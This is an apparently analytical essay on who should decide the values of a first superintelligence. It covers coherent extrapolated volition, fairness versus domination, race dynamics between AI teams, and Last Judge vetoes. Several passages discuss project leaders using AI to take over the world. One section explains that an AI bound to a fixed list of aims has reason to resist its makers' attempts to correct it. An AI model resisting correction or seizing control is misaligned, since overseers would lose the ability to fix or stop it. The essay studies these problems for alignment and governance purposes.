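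Unfairness and domination often occur together, but they are different. Wyoming and California each elect two United States senators, so a resident of Wyoming has more than sixty times the representation in the Senate of a resident of California. That may be unfair, but it does not let Wyoming dominate Californians. Conversely, a fair lottery to choose a world dictator would give everyone an equal chance, but the winner would still dominate everyone else.

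### The benevolent hijacker

Suppose the head of a project uses her AI to take over the world without killing anyone. She ends war and poverty and leaves people free to live almost exactly as they like. They are happier than before. She could take all of this away tomorrow, and no court, army or election could stop her, but she never does.

On the outcomes account, the ruler has done nothing wrong and may have done much good. On the fairness account, she has wronged billions of people by deciding alone what they should have decided together. On the domination account, her subjects are unfree because they can live as they like only while she allows it.

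Carlsmith imagines a case that points the other way. A group of honest, kind people who obey every law want to use their resources to make paperclips. They are cleverer and better organised than everyone else, and through fair and voluntary deals they gradually become more powerful than all other groups combined. Everyone else keeps plenty of space to live well, but most of the future's resources go into paperclips. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but a very different sort of problem from killing people and taking their property. On the outcomes account, the difference matters only if it changes the results.

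| Case | Outcomes | Fairness | Domination |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team imposes a cruel constitution for ever | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| A benevolent hijacker seizes control | Not wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| A fair lottery picks a dictator, who rules well | Not wrong | Perhaps not wrong | Wrong |
| Law-abiding paperclip-lovers come to own most resources | A great loss | Depends on whether fairness requires equal shares or only honest dealing | Wrong if nobody could check them |

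Domination by a kind ruler might not be so bad. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that even a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, because they could not remove it if they came to object. Luck replies that the same reasoning would apply to God, who could interfere in anyone's choices and could not be overthrown, so people who want God to exist should reject some step in Sparrow's argument. Charles Sturt University's *Super-AI* quotes Luck's conclusion that a loss of freedom would not be what made such an AI bad, if it gave people as much freedom as possible and kept only the power to interfere for the right reasons.

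Luck's reply does little to defend a human hijacker. The God he has in mind knows everything and always does what is best, but the head of an AI project can make mistakes, change her mind or come under the influence of bad advisers, and her subjects have no protection if she does. This is why domination seems the best explanation of what is wrong with her rule. It explains why permanence matters, since people can survive a foolish government if they can remove it, and why her rule can be wrong even if her subjects are happy.

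But the domination account also raises a difficulty for Yudkowsky's proposal. An AI that gave everyone's wishes equal weight would be fair, but it might still dominate everyone if nobody could stop it. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would replace itself or shut down if people's extrapolated wishes were against it. The AI would then be controlled by what people would want under better conditions. Pettit requires control by the people who actually live under the power, and they may want something different.

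### The claim that every choice is selfish

A sceptic could argue that all these distinctions are pointless, because whatever builders do, they do because they want to. In Arbital's blunt version, everything I do originates in myself and is therefore equally selfish, so I might as well declare myself God-Emperor of the Universe.

This confuses a choice that comes from me with a choice that is for my benefit. The eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler made a similar point against people who thought all action was selfish. My desire to help a neighbour is my own, but it aims at the neighbour's good. A judge makes a choice whether she recuses herself from her brother's trial or stays and acquits him, but we don't consider the two equally corrupt.

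Arbital replies by asking builders what would be the "least jerky" thing to do. Someone who loves volcano lairs and has the AI build one for everybody is not being selfish, but is still being a jerk to people who don't want one. Good intentions are not enough, so builders also have to ask what other people want. Arbital argues that doing what everyone would agree on if they knew more is about the least jerky thing anyone can do.

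The sceptic is right that no choice of procedure is neutral, and a clever builder could exploit this. In Yudkowsky's story, the al-Qaeda programmers know that only about a quarter of the world is Muslim, but they expect anyone who thinks for long enough to see the truth of Islam. They therefore want the AI to extrapolate people's wishes a fairly long way. They don't specify a result, but they choose the procedure partly for the result they hope to get. Their influence depends on how well they can predict the outcome, and Yudkowsky's rule against checking the result and trying again would not stop a builder who guessed correctly the first time. Even so, the sceptic's argument shows only that builders can't avoid having some influence, which is no reason for them to take as much as possible.

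### Extrapolating only the builders

A more careful objector could agree that builders should respect other people and still recommend that they begin with themselves. The builders would have the AI extrapolate only their own values, meaning what they alone would want if they knew more, and act on the result. If those values favour sharing power with everyone, the AI will share it. If they don't, sharing would have been a mistake by the builders' own standards. On this argument, the builders lose nothing by starting with themselves but might lose a great deal by sharing power immediately.

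Carlsmith points out that Yudkowsky is poorly placed to object, because he often argues this way himself. When critics say that his proposal leaves something out, he tends to reply that people's extrapolated wishes will include it if it matters. Arbital uses the same reply to explain why the AI should not consult animals at the start, and admits that it could equally support consulting only the builders. Carlsmith's deeper objection is that, in a simple version of Yudkowsky's ethics, the right choice for a person is whatever their extrapolated values would favour. Builders who follow those values therefore choose correctly by definition, yet Yudkowsky seems to be advising them to risk a mistake instead.

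The reply based on fairness is that taking control may already be wrong, whatever the AI later advises. Carlsmith imagines a man whose mother is drowning and who stops to ask a genie what he should do. The genie tells him that he should have saved his mother, who has just drowned. Similarly, builders who take over the world to find out whether they should may learn that they shouldn't have. Unlike the man, who can't bring back his mother, they could hand power back, but they impose a risk on everyone else in the meantime. If there is a 90% chance that their values favour sharing, everyone else faces a 10% chance of permanent exclusion, which they never agreed to.

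This reply defeats the claim that there is nothing to lose, provided that a seizure of power can wrong people even if it ends well. Someone who cares only about outcomes will not accept that, and could say a takeover lasting a few minutes hardly matters if it leads to the right result. Carlsmith also argues that if the builders exclude people because different values would make the future worse by the builders' standards, the same reasoning could exclude one group after another until only the builders were left. It might then divide the builders as well.

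The reply from agreement in advance is more practical. Arbital compares the problem to two scientists disagreeing about the mass of an electron. Neither would let the other program a preferred figure into an AI, but both might accept an AI that weighed the evidence by rules they shared. Similarly, Alice cannot easily persuade Carol, Dennis and Evelyn that the AI should follow her extrapolated values and not Bob's. They have more reason to support a plan that includes everyone, especially before anybody knows the result. They could also set up checks now to keep whoever builds the AI to the plan. A project that intends to extrapolate only its own values gives outsiders a reason to race against it or stop it.

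Carlsmith connects this to the puzzle of Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds a man stranded in the desert and will take him to the city only if she can tell that he will pay her when they arrive. Paying brings him no further benefit once he is in the city, but if he were someone who would refuse to pay then, she would have left him in the desert. Similarly, others have good reason not to help builders gain power if those builders would keep it whenever they could get away with it.

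This argument is strong while the builders still need other people's money, chips, staff or permission, but much weaker once a project is so far ahead that it needs nobody. It also doesn't fully justify equal shares. An unsigned comment below the Arbital article notes that equal weight would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator. If the aim is to prevent conflict, it might be better to give powerful people enough influence that they have no reason to defect. Infants and uncontacted tribes have nothing to bargain with, and Arbital's main reason for including them is that ignoring them would be unkind, which is an argument from fairness.

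The builders are also fallible. The argument for starting with their own values works only if those values are sound and the AI extrapolates them correctly. Power often changes people, and they easily believe they deserve it. The builders might avoid some of this by having the AI extrapolate from who they were before they took control. But Yudkowsky insisted that extrapolation has to begin from a person's present self, so a flaw that was there from the start might survive it. If the AI extrapolated everyone's values, one person's peculiar flaws would have very little effect.

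Suppose each builder independently has a 5% chance of holding values that everyone else would find monstrous. One builder acting alone would carry a 5% risk of disaster, but the chance that a majority of five would hold such values is only about 0.1%. Real builders are not independent, since they choose colleagues who think like them, and widening the group would not correct an error in the software that extrapolated everyone's values. Fallibility is therefore a good reason to consult a large and varied group, but not necessarily to consult all of humanity with equal weight.

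The rest of humanity may also be worse than the builders. Yudkowsky considered a case in which 80% of people would remain selfish even after extrapolation and would vote to exclude the other 20%. He thought the programmers could refuse to run the AI if they foresaw this, because refusing would leave humanity no worse off than before. But he did not think they were entitled to correct the result and then run it.

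## What the design criteria require and where they conflict

Yudkowsky set seven aims for the design of the first superintelligence. Because of these aims, he would not let programmers correct humanity's wishes, even if the programmers hated the result. Only some of the aims concern hijacking, and a project could meet several of the others while taking over the world.

### Seven aims for the first superintelligence

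| Aim | What it asks of the builders | Does it guard against hijacking? |
|---|---|---|
| Defend humans, their future and humane nature | Protect people's lives, and also liberty, love, fun and the wish to be better | Hardly, since a kind ruler could do the same |
| Allow for moral growth | Leave room for people to discover that a normal practice is a great wrong | Indirectly, by keeping one group's morality from becoming permanent |
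| Avoid lasting regret | Provide a way out if the builders chose badly | Indirectly, by making their choices reversible |
| Avoid hijacking humanity's destiny | Take no larger say than anyone else | Directly |
| Give people no motive to fight over the AI | Choose a plan that rivals could accept | Indirectly, by weakening the reasons to race |
| Keep humankind in charge of its destiny | Return decisions to people as they become able to make them | Directly |
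| Help people | Leave them better off | Hardly, for the same reason as the first aim |

A benevolent hijacker could defend and help people, but she could not keep humankind in charge. Yudkowsky did not want humanity to hand its future even to "a humane external god", although he preferred that to extinction. He expected people's actual votes to count for more as people grew wiser, until a direct vote could settle things. The plan's weakness is that the AI would judge when people had become wise enough. Colonial governments also promised self-rule to subjects who were not yet "ready", and they too decided when those subjects were ready.

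Moral growth and regret require different things of a design. Yudkowsky suggested that later generations might condemn practices such as sending children to school and keeping chimpanzees in cages. An AI that allows for moral growth would help people make such discoveries. To prevent regret, it would also need some way to act on them, because a civilisation could understand that a rule was wrong and still be unable to change it.

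### What governments might want as well

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, asked what governments and other institutions should look for in any plan for superintelligence. They tried not to favour one ideology, so they asked, for example, whether the arrival of superintelligence should make people care more about economic equality than they do now, or care about it in a different way. Some of their twelve criteria, such as safety and rules that can adapt, are close to Yudkowsky's. Others differ from his or even conflict with them.

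One criterion is speed. If superintelligence led to a cure for ageing, many people who might have lived to benefit would die during a twenty-year delay. Bostrom and colleagues also want decisions about AI to be quick, perhaps quicker than states can negotiate and ratify a treaty, unless someone can slow development to match the pace of decisions. Deciding that quickly would make it hard to consult eight billion people.

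They also care more about sharing benefits than about sharing votes. A village girl in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would bear part of the risk, so they think fairness entitles her to part of the gain. This might cost very little. By their calculation, 5% of world output could pay everyone $40,000 a year if the economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, which takes about six doublings. In a world that rich, raising the share that the owners of the wealth give away from nothing to 0.1% would matter much more than raising it from 0.1% to 10%. But a hijacker could afford to be generous too, so the incomes of the people she ruled would not show that she had a right to rule them.

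Another criterion, continuity, is meant to limit how much AI concentrates or reshuffles wealth and power. It would protect ordinary people from a takeover, but also protect people who are already powerful. Yudkowsky would give the powerful the same weight as everyone else.

The criteria conflict most clearly over emergencies. Superintelligence might make it cheap to build a weapon that could destroy humanity. Bostrom and colleagues think that somebody should then be able to stabilise the world in time, which might require establishing a singleton. Anyone with the power to do that could also hijack the future. They would allow it only if a catastrophe were approaching, but whoever held the power might also decide whether one was.

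### Why a fixed list fails even if the AI obeys it

Direct specification is a good test of these criteria because it can fail even when the engineering is good. Suppose a project writes ten principles, and its AI understands and obeys them exactly. Yudkowsky thought this assumption was too generous, because moral principles are addressed to people who already have human emotions, and an AI without those emotions would lack the common sense needed to interpret the principles.

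Lengthening the list to cover more of what people care about helps only a little. Arbital mentions the philosopher William Frankena's list of things worth having for their own sake. It has about thirty entries, starting with life and health, and Arbital still calls it certainly incomplete.

Even completeness would not be enough. In an example on Arbital, ancient Greeks build a superintelligence and tell it to promote glorious death in battle. If the AI obeyed them perfectly, it would still be arranging battles today. The Greeks wrongly assumed that their morality needed no further correction, and a modern team that wrote down its best principles would make the same mistake.

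People who came to regret the list could not easily change it. An AI that cares only about carrying out its list has a reason to stop anyone from editing that list, because it can foresee that with a different one it would do less of what the present one requires. Perfect obedience to the list makes this problem worse, because a less reliable AI might let its makers correct it.

The chance of a mistake is high. If each of ten principles has a 70% chance of being right, in line with Yudkowsky's guess about his own ten rights, and the chances are independent, the chance that all ten are right is only about 3%. At 95% each, it is about 60%. Adding principles covers more of what people value but makes it more likely that at least one is wrong.

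Even a good principle can fail when circumstances change. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of "one person, one vote". If digital minds could vote and copy themselves, a faction could win an election by making enough copies. To prevent this, a democracy would have to deny some persons an equal vote or restrict the creation of new ones. Consent could also lose its value as a safeguard if an AI could persuade almost anyone to agree to almost anything. Few people drafting a bill of rights in 1950 would have thought of either problem.

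A list is easiest to defend if it is much less ambitious, with only a few prohibitions, such as those on slavery, torture and genocide, and everything else left to people. Bostrom and colleagues point out that international law already forbids all three, even if states agree otherwise, so the builders would not be imposing a private opinion. Everyone could also read the list and object to it beforehand, which is impossible with a procedure's future decisions. A list could also protect people from changes that are not improvements. For example, Arbital suggests that a civilisation left to itself might accidentally "bliss out" while its members were altering their own brains.

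Some democracies entrench principles this way. Germany's 1949 constitution forbids any amendment that would remove its protection of human dignity. The drafters remembered that the Reichstag had voted away its own powers in 1933.

This is a strong defence of entrenching a few prohibitions, but a weaker defence of having an AI enforce them unchanged for ever. German judges' interpretations of "dignity" develop, and the German people could adopt a new constitution. A project could give its AI similar arrangements, with judges and an amendment process, but the result would be a procedure with some limits on it. Much of the power held by the people who wrote the list would then pass to whoever wrote the rules for amendment.

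### Giving people no reason to fight

Building one team's list of principles into an AI also gives other teams a reason to finish theirs first. Yudkowsky wanted a plan that avoided this. If every project intended to do much the same thing with its AI, it would matter less which one finished first.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

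A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity toward the rival. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

A team that cuts its safety slightly becomes more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. The teams reach equilibrium when none can do better by changing its own safety alone. If there are n teams and none knows how capable any of them is, itself included, each will choose

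s = μ/(en),

up to a maximum of 1. The teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ, so a higher μ means that skill matters more in the race and cutting corners matters less.

When μ is 0.5, two teams at maximum enmity choose a safety of 0.25, which means a 75% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity reduces that chance to 50%, and at an enmity of 0.25 both teams take every precaution. Because enmity (e) and the number of teams (n) are multiplied together, halving either one lowers the risk by the same amount.

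Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity between teams by building trust, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims. They also found, to their surprise, that the race is safest when nobody knows how capable the teams are. Teams that reveal their capabilities could therefore make the race more dangerous, even though being open about their intentions might make it safer.

A simpler example, not from the paper, shows the choice facing one team. Suppose the team has a 40% chance of winning if it is cautious and a 70% chance if it is hasty. Suppose too that the other teams match its pace, so the first AI, whoever builds it, has a 90% chance of being safe after a cautious race and a 60% chance after a hasty one. The team then values caution at 0.9(1 − 0.6e) and haste at 0.6(1 − 0.3e).

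| Enmity (e) | Value of caution | Value of haste |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.42 |

Hurrying is the better choice only if e is above about 0.83, meaning the team values a rival's safe victory at less than a sixth of its own. Caution would be better even with a plan that rivals found only tolerable. If the rival's AI would be 90% safe whatever the team did, the threshold would fall to about 0.78, because hurrying would no longer make the rival's AI more dangerous as well.

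These numbers are invented, and the model leaves out a good deal. For instance, it treats every precaution as a handicap, but a reader in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* argued that teams may have to make their systems safe in some respects for them to be effective at all. If so, skipping precautions would help teams less than it does in the model.

A more basic objection is that only people who would not fight anyway would adopt a plan for sharing, since people who want the world for themselves would reject it. Yudkowsky came close to admitting this. He set aside projects whose leaders simply want power or never doubt themselves, and said he did not know whether the rest would have anything to fight over.

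The objection does not account for people who would share if they trusted others to do the same. Two teams may both prefer a shared future and still race because each suspects the other's intentions. If each publishes a plan that outsiders can check, the other has less to fear from losing. Employees, investors and governments can also favour a team that has such a plan, which puts pressure on leaders who would not otherwise adopt one.

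Selfish people may also have a reason to agree while nobody knows who will win. Bostrom and colleagues think most people would rather be certain of power over their own life than take a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of none. Both options average one life, but the harm of losing control of your own life is much greater than the benefit of gaining control of nine others.

This reason weakens as one team pulls ahead, and it never applied to someone who wants unlimited power. Great wealth might not end the conflict either. A comment below Arbital's article notes that many people care about what happens in the whole world, not only in their own lives. Someone who believes that everyone must live by one religion will not be satisfied with a larger income. Giving people no motive to fight is therefore worth aiming for mainly because it might stop a race between moderate people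 who distrust one another, but other people would still have to restrain the ambitious.

### Checking the result without steering it

A project that leaves the outcome open will still want to check that it has not made a terrible mistake. But if its members look at the predicted outcome, they may want to change whatever they dislike. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who have built an AI to follow humanity's considered wishes. If they look at the predicted outcome, they may be horrified that nobody dies gloriously in battle, and override it. But if they refuse to look, they could miss a design error that leads the AI to turn their world into paperclips.

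Yudkowsky considered appointing a Last Judge, a person who sees the predicted outcome and may only approve it or stop it. His rule was that "steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not". Arbital suggests putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the judge rejects the outcome, so that the programmers learn nothing else about what the judge saw.

The judge could easily stop a good future. Yudkowsky thought that any future, however good, would contain something that would horrify people now. An American abolitionist of 1800 who saw the year 2000 would have been glad that slavery had ended, but might have been disgusted by marriages between black and white people.

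Suppose that 10% of predicted outcomes are disasters. The judge stops 90% of the disasters, but also stops 30% of the good outcomes because they are shocking. The chance that an approved outcome is a disaster falls from 10% to about 1.6%, but three-quarters of the outcomes that the judge stops would have been good.

That is acceptable if stopping leaves humanity no worse off, as Yudkowsky assumed. But his assumption holds only if nobody else is about to build a superintelligence. In a close race, stopping could let a rival with no judge decide the future. A judge who knew this might approve a doubtful outcome, so the check would be weakest in close races, which also make mistakes most likely.

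An off switch can also turn into a steering wheel if the project is allowed to try again. Suppose the judge would approve a fraction p of the outcomes that the project might produce, and the project keeps trying until one passes. Together they have narrowed the future by

log₂(1/p)

bits. A judge who rejects only the worst 5% of outcomes exerts 0.07 bits of influence. A judge who approves only one outcome in sixteen exerts four bits, as much as someone who picks a favourite from sixteen.

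This is why Yudkowsky's limit of about three attempts, or 1.6 bits, matters as much as the limit on the judge's powers. If outcomes vary at random, the best of three by the builders' standards will on average be better than 75% of possible outcomes, and the best of sixteen better than 94%. He was more willing to let the team try a few definitions of humanity's wishes to find out whether any gave a clear answer, as long as the team looked only at whether people's wishes agreed, not at what they agreed on.

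Repeated attempts are also dangerous because, as Arbital points out, a design that finally passes after a dozen failures probably has flaws that nobody can see. If a team's designs are sound one time in twenty, have a hidden flaw one time in twenty, and have visible faults the rest of the time, the team will need about ten attempts to get a design past the judge. That design will be as likely to be flawed as sound.

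Limiting the judge to a yes-or-no verdict and allowing very few attempts is a good way to keep builders from shaping the future in detail. It is less effective when one question matters more than all the others. For example, a single veto could decide whether humans give up their bodies, and the people who appoint the judge may know beforehand how the judge will react.

### Protecting minorities without dictating to everyone

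This arrangement is hardest to defend when the AI correctly predicts humanity's wishes and those wishes are cruel. Yudkowsky's correspondent Christian Rovner was uncomfortable that nothing in the design stopped a selfish 80% from disenfranchising everyone else. Yudkowsky replied that "either humanity has the power of determination, or the programmers do." He argued that an AI can learn about an inalienable right only from people who believe in it. If most people would not believe in it even after reflection, he said, building it into the design would give a minority power over them.

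Programmers could forbid a majority from disenfranchising a minority, and leave everything else open, without determining humanity's future. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity's considered wishes would favour disenfranchisement. Ruling it out narrows the future by log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits, which is about a tenth of what Yudkowsky allowed for three attempts. If he was right to hope that most people are better than that, the prohibition would probably change nothing.

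His fear of error is a better reason to leave rights out. Programmers might word a right badly, as the example of digital voters suggests, and later generations might be unable to remove it. But leaving a right out can have equally permanent effects, because the 80% could rewrite the AI to exclude the others for ever. Yudkowsky also accepted that humanity's considered wishes might lead to a bill of rights that bound all later generations, even if they changed their minds. So he objected to permanent rights only if programmers chose them.

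Rovner would have preferred a design in which nobody could coerce anyone. The AI would follow each person's wishes about their own life, with no collective decision. Yudkowsky answered that people who start with a collective decision can later choose to live separately, but people who start separately would have no common procedure for changing the arrangement. He also worried that an AI following only a baby's own wishes might not help the baby grow into an ordinary person, since babies do not want that yet.

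A Last Judge could partly serve as a bill of rights. If the judge would veto any outcome in which a majority enslaved a minority, the minority would have some protection even without a written right. The project would also gain less by abusing the veto than by writing its own rules, because a veto would leave it with no AI rather than with an outcome altered to suit it.

Arbital later described a more elaborate compromise. It considers a world in which 90% of people would want, even after reflection, to own artificial people as slaves. The AI would first work out what all of humanity wanted, then what the project's contributors wanted, giving more weight to those who had contributed more. It would use the contributors' wishes only to decide whether they could accept humanity's answer. If they could not, the AI would consult humanity again but leave out the parts of people's wishes that would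 ignore everyone else if given unchecked power. The contributors would have another yes-or-no vote, and if they refused again, the AI would shut down.

This process can end in only three ways, so it gives the contributors at most 1.6 bits of influence, the same as three attempts. People who think it is acceptable to ignore others would also find it hard to complain if the AI ignored them. But the contributors would have a veto that nobody else had, contrary to the principle that builders deserve no larger vote. Somebody would also have to define concern for others precisely enough for an AI to remove the wishes that lacked it, which is close to what Yudkowsky called taking over the world by proxy.

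The veto is easier to defend than the filter. Arbital argues that fairness cannot require people to run a machine they would regret having built, and most people would accept this about any other machine. But this doesn't justify the filter, because a right to withhold your own work does not include a right to decide which of other people's wishes should count. The veto also would not reliably protect the slaves in Arbital's example. They would not exist yet and would have no vote at any stage, so their freedom would depend on whether the contributors objected.

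## How coherent extrapolated volition would work

Judges, vetoes and filters are useful only if an AI can first work out what humanity would want. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is the fullest account of how it might do that. The AI would model the people now alive, predict what they would want under better conditions, look for wishes they would share, and act only on those. It would then use the shared wishes to replace the whole procedure with something people would prefer.

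### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky introduces the idea with a man called Fred, who must choose between two closed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition is to have box B, because he wants the diamond and would ask for box B if he knew where it was. A friend who knew this and still handed over box A would be following Fred's instructions without helping him. Knowing Fred's volition doesn't settle how to help him, though. The friend could tell him the truth, quietly move the diamond into box A, or let him lose so that he chooses more carefully next time.

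Fred is only one fact away from asking for box B. Yudkowsky then supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer and asks what code he would want a superintelligence to have. Fred would need years of education to answer. He would come to reject many of the beliefs he grew up with, and chance events along the way could lead him to write quite different programs. Yet some of his present wishes already apply. He would not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips, even though he has never heard of either.

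Yudkowsky uses three rough measures to describe how reliable such predictions are. Spread is unpredictability. If an AI can predict only a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, your volition about the banana is spread. Muddle is self-contradiction. You are muddled if you would not want the banana once you had it, but would complain if you didn't get it. Fred would be muddled about the diamond if he refused to discuss whether it might be in box B, but was still indignant when he found box A empty.

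Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. At a short distance, Fred agrees as soon as someone tells him about box B. At a medium distance, he would need long education and argument before the wish seemed obvious. At a long distance, he would not understand the wish. A distant wish can still have little spread, since an AI could be nearly certain that Fred would come to want something he can't yet understand.

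Yudkowsky thought people should extrapolate only short distances when acting on one another's behalf. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a politician who overrules him can't claim to be following his wishes. But Yudkowsky also thought that giving Fred a genie that would warn him about a fatal wish and then grant it was little better than shooting him. He therefore allowed the AI to extrapolate further than he would let any human, which gives anyone worried about domination reason to be uneasy.

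### From eight billion people to a shared answer

The AI would begin with a model of each living person, based on a full reading of the brain or on something rougher. Ideally, in Yudkowsky's description, it would find out what each person would believe after gaining new knowledge, thinking for a year, and growing up for another fifty years. The AI would try to approximate this by estimating the result, without putting real people through the process, and could skip details that made no difference to the shared answer.

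He describes the better conditions as those in which we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had matured together. Fred, for example, needed to know more about the boxes. Someone else might plan to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week of thought would find a simple way that uses three ropes and a teddy bear.

Becoming more the people we wish we were is harder to define. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The AI looks into his mind and finds that he simply hates Steve. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by his plan. The AI therefore leaves the murder out of his volition. It treats the hatred as a flaw because Fred himself wants to be rid of it. The AI first works out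 which of his desires he would want it to count, and then what those desires favour. On Arbital, Yudkowsky later admitted that this raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others.

The AI would also predict how people would influence one another, because nobody grows up in isolation. It could ignore influences that people would not want it to count, such as the appeal of trashy television.

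Next, the AI would look for agreement, which Yudkowsky calls coherence. Agreement grows as more people share a wish and hold it more firmly, and it shrinks as others oppose it, though muddled opposition counts for less. Somebody has to choose exactly how to weight these factors. Unlike in a majority vote, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might win over a weak, muddled one held by 60%.

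Yudkowsky thought people who disagree so much now could agree after extrapolation, because many of their disputes come from factual mistakes, poor reasoning, or impulses they would rather not have. He also thought goodwill adds up in a way that hatred does not. Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things, so their wishes cancel out. Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other, like the light waves in a laser. But hatred would add up just as well if most groups despised the same small minority.

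The procedure does not require people to agree about everything. In a remark on LessWrong's page about CEV, Yudkowsky explained that "coherent" means the AI should act only on the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that cohere, and elsewhere keep acceptable options open without choosing between them. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate at all, the AI should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess.

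### Why a "no" needs less agreement than a "yes"

In the essay's first version, the AI needed less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. The measure of control in bits helps to show why. Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures. Ruling out one of them takes

log₂(100/99) ≈ 0.014 bits,

while steering humanity into one of them takes

log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 bits,

more than 450 times as much. If the AI blocks one future by mistake, people still have 99 others. If it imposes one by mistake, they have lost all the rest. This applies only to narrow prohibitions, because ruling out 99 futures is the same as choosing the one that remains. Yudkowsky accordingly required more agreement as the range of forbidden futures grew.

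Distance and spread also weaken the case for bringing something about faster than the case for preventing something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our very distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can understand. Yudkowsky thought this would probably justify stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, in case we regretted it later. He didn't think it would justify filling people's lives with cheesecake.

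Within two days of writing this, Yudkowsky decided that he had confused the initial dynamic, which is meant to find out what people want to come next, with what he called a "Nice Place to Live", a lasting arrangement that people might enjoy. Caution about "yes" suits a lasting arrangement, but in an initial dynamic it can entrench the programmers' first attempt. Suppose any positive change needs the support of 95% of people, and 85% would prefer a better procedure. The programmers' version stays in force, and the 85% cannot lower the threshold, because that is also a positive change.

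He therefore allowed the rules about agreement in the initial dynamic only if they did not make the dynamic too hard to replace. He thought a strong enough win might have to be able to rewrite everything. For similar reasons, he left out another rule he liked, that the AI should set a few simple background rules for everyone and not manage individual lives. He argued that such rules are guesses and are harder to remove than to add later.

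This makes the programmers' mistakes easier to correct, but it also removes a safeguard. Rewriting the whole procedure is the most far-reaching change the AI could make, and it is the one for which Yudkowsky relaxed the demand for agreement. If the AI misread what humanity wanted at that point, the original, stricter demand would no longer hold it back.

The rewrite is still essential to the proposal. The AI would work out what method of extrapolation people would want, and more generally what code they would want it to run. The answer might be a better version of CEV, a legislature, a constitution or no AI at all. Yudkowsky thought the programmers could therefore start with a procedure that was merely satisfactory, and spend years testing and improving it before letting it replace itself.

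### Preventing deaths and leaving lives alone

Suppose a rival project is about to launch an AI that would turn everyone into paperclips. Many of the people the first AI is modeling have never heard of either project, but nearly all of them would want someone to stop the rival's machine if they knew what it would do. This wish is a short distance from what they already want, and it has little spread or muddle. A few people might want humanity to end, but they would be far too few to outweigh everyone else. The wish is also a narrow "no", which even the cautious rules would let the AI act on, so it would stop the launch.

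Suppose the AI looks for a way to live that everyone would agree on. Some people want to farm, some want to live in huge cities, and some want to leave their bodies and live as software. More knowledge settles a few of these disagreements. For example, a man who wants to move to Mars for the quiet may lose interest when he learns how noisy the air pumps are. But most of the differences remain, and many people's wishes depend on choices they have not yet made. The AI would therefore leave the options open. It would not move everyone into computers even if 55% would eventually prefer to live as software, and it would not look for an average between a farm and a city. Yudkowsky makes the same point on Arbital, where he says the AI should save people from a paperclip maximiser and let them choose their own pizza toppings.

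Some disagreements about how to live are harder for the AI to stay out of, because they concern what other people may do. Someone who thinks everyone must follow one religion will not regard freedom of worship as neutral. If the AI does nothing because people disagree, it in effect sides against that person. That may well be the best result, but requiring agreement does not make the AI neutral between people who want a common way of life and people who want to be left alone.

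Yudkowsky expected the AI to give civilisation "emergency first aid" rather than plan everyone's future. He did not want it to argue with people or show them its reasoning, because he feared they would consult their extrapolated selves instead of developing their own philosophy. Withholding its reasoning would help people stay independent but make the AI's decisions harder to check. Someone who disagreed with a decision could not find out whether the AI had understood them better than they understood themselves or had made a mistake.

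### Safeguards against hijacking

Under this design, the builders get no extra vote, and the AI shuts down or replaces itself if people would not want it to run.

Yudkowsky stressed that this exit follows from the design itself and is not a separate clause he added. An AI that does what people would want has no reason to resist being switched off if they would want it gone, whereas an AI with a fixed list of aims has a reason to resist correction. If the AI could predict that people would be horrified by one of its policies in fifty years, it would change the policy now, without waiting for them to protest.

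But the exit depends on the rest of the procedure working correctly. Yudkowsky joked that someone could build a program that replaced Fred with a potted plant, read his wishes from the waving leaves, and still call it a volition extrapolator. That program would be unlikely to report that Fred wanted it switched off. A less absurd mistake could have the same effect. If the AI wrongly believed that anyone who understood it would approve of it, it would treat every real objection as a sign that the objector did not understand. So the safeguard works badly against a procedure that misunderstands people in its own favour, though it works well against a good procedure that is unpopular.

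### Whether values cohere

Human values may contradict one another too deeply for extrapolation to repair. In *Superintelligence odds and ends I*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2014) argued, for example, that nearly everyone would reject a future in which people lie in bed for ever with electrodes giving them constant pleasure. He thought this is because the people in it would have nothing left to strive for.

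We therefore want a future, F₁, in which there is something to strive for, which means that F₁ must lack something. Let F₂ be the same future with the missing thing supplied. F₂ must be better, since the missing thing was worth striving for. If F₂ also lacks something worth having, there is a still better future, F₃, and so on. Häggström feared that each step improves on the last and yet the sequence soon ends with the electrodes. Even a superintelligence would then have no acceptable future to offer. He did not know how serious the problem was.

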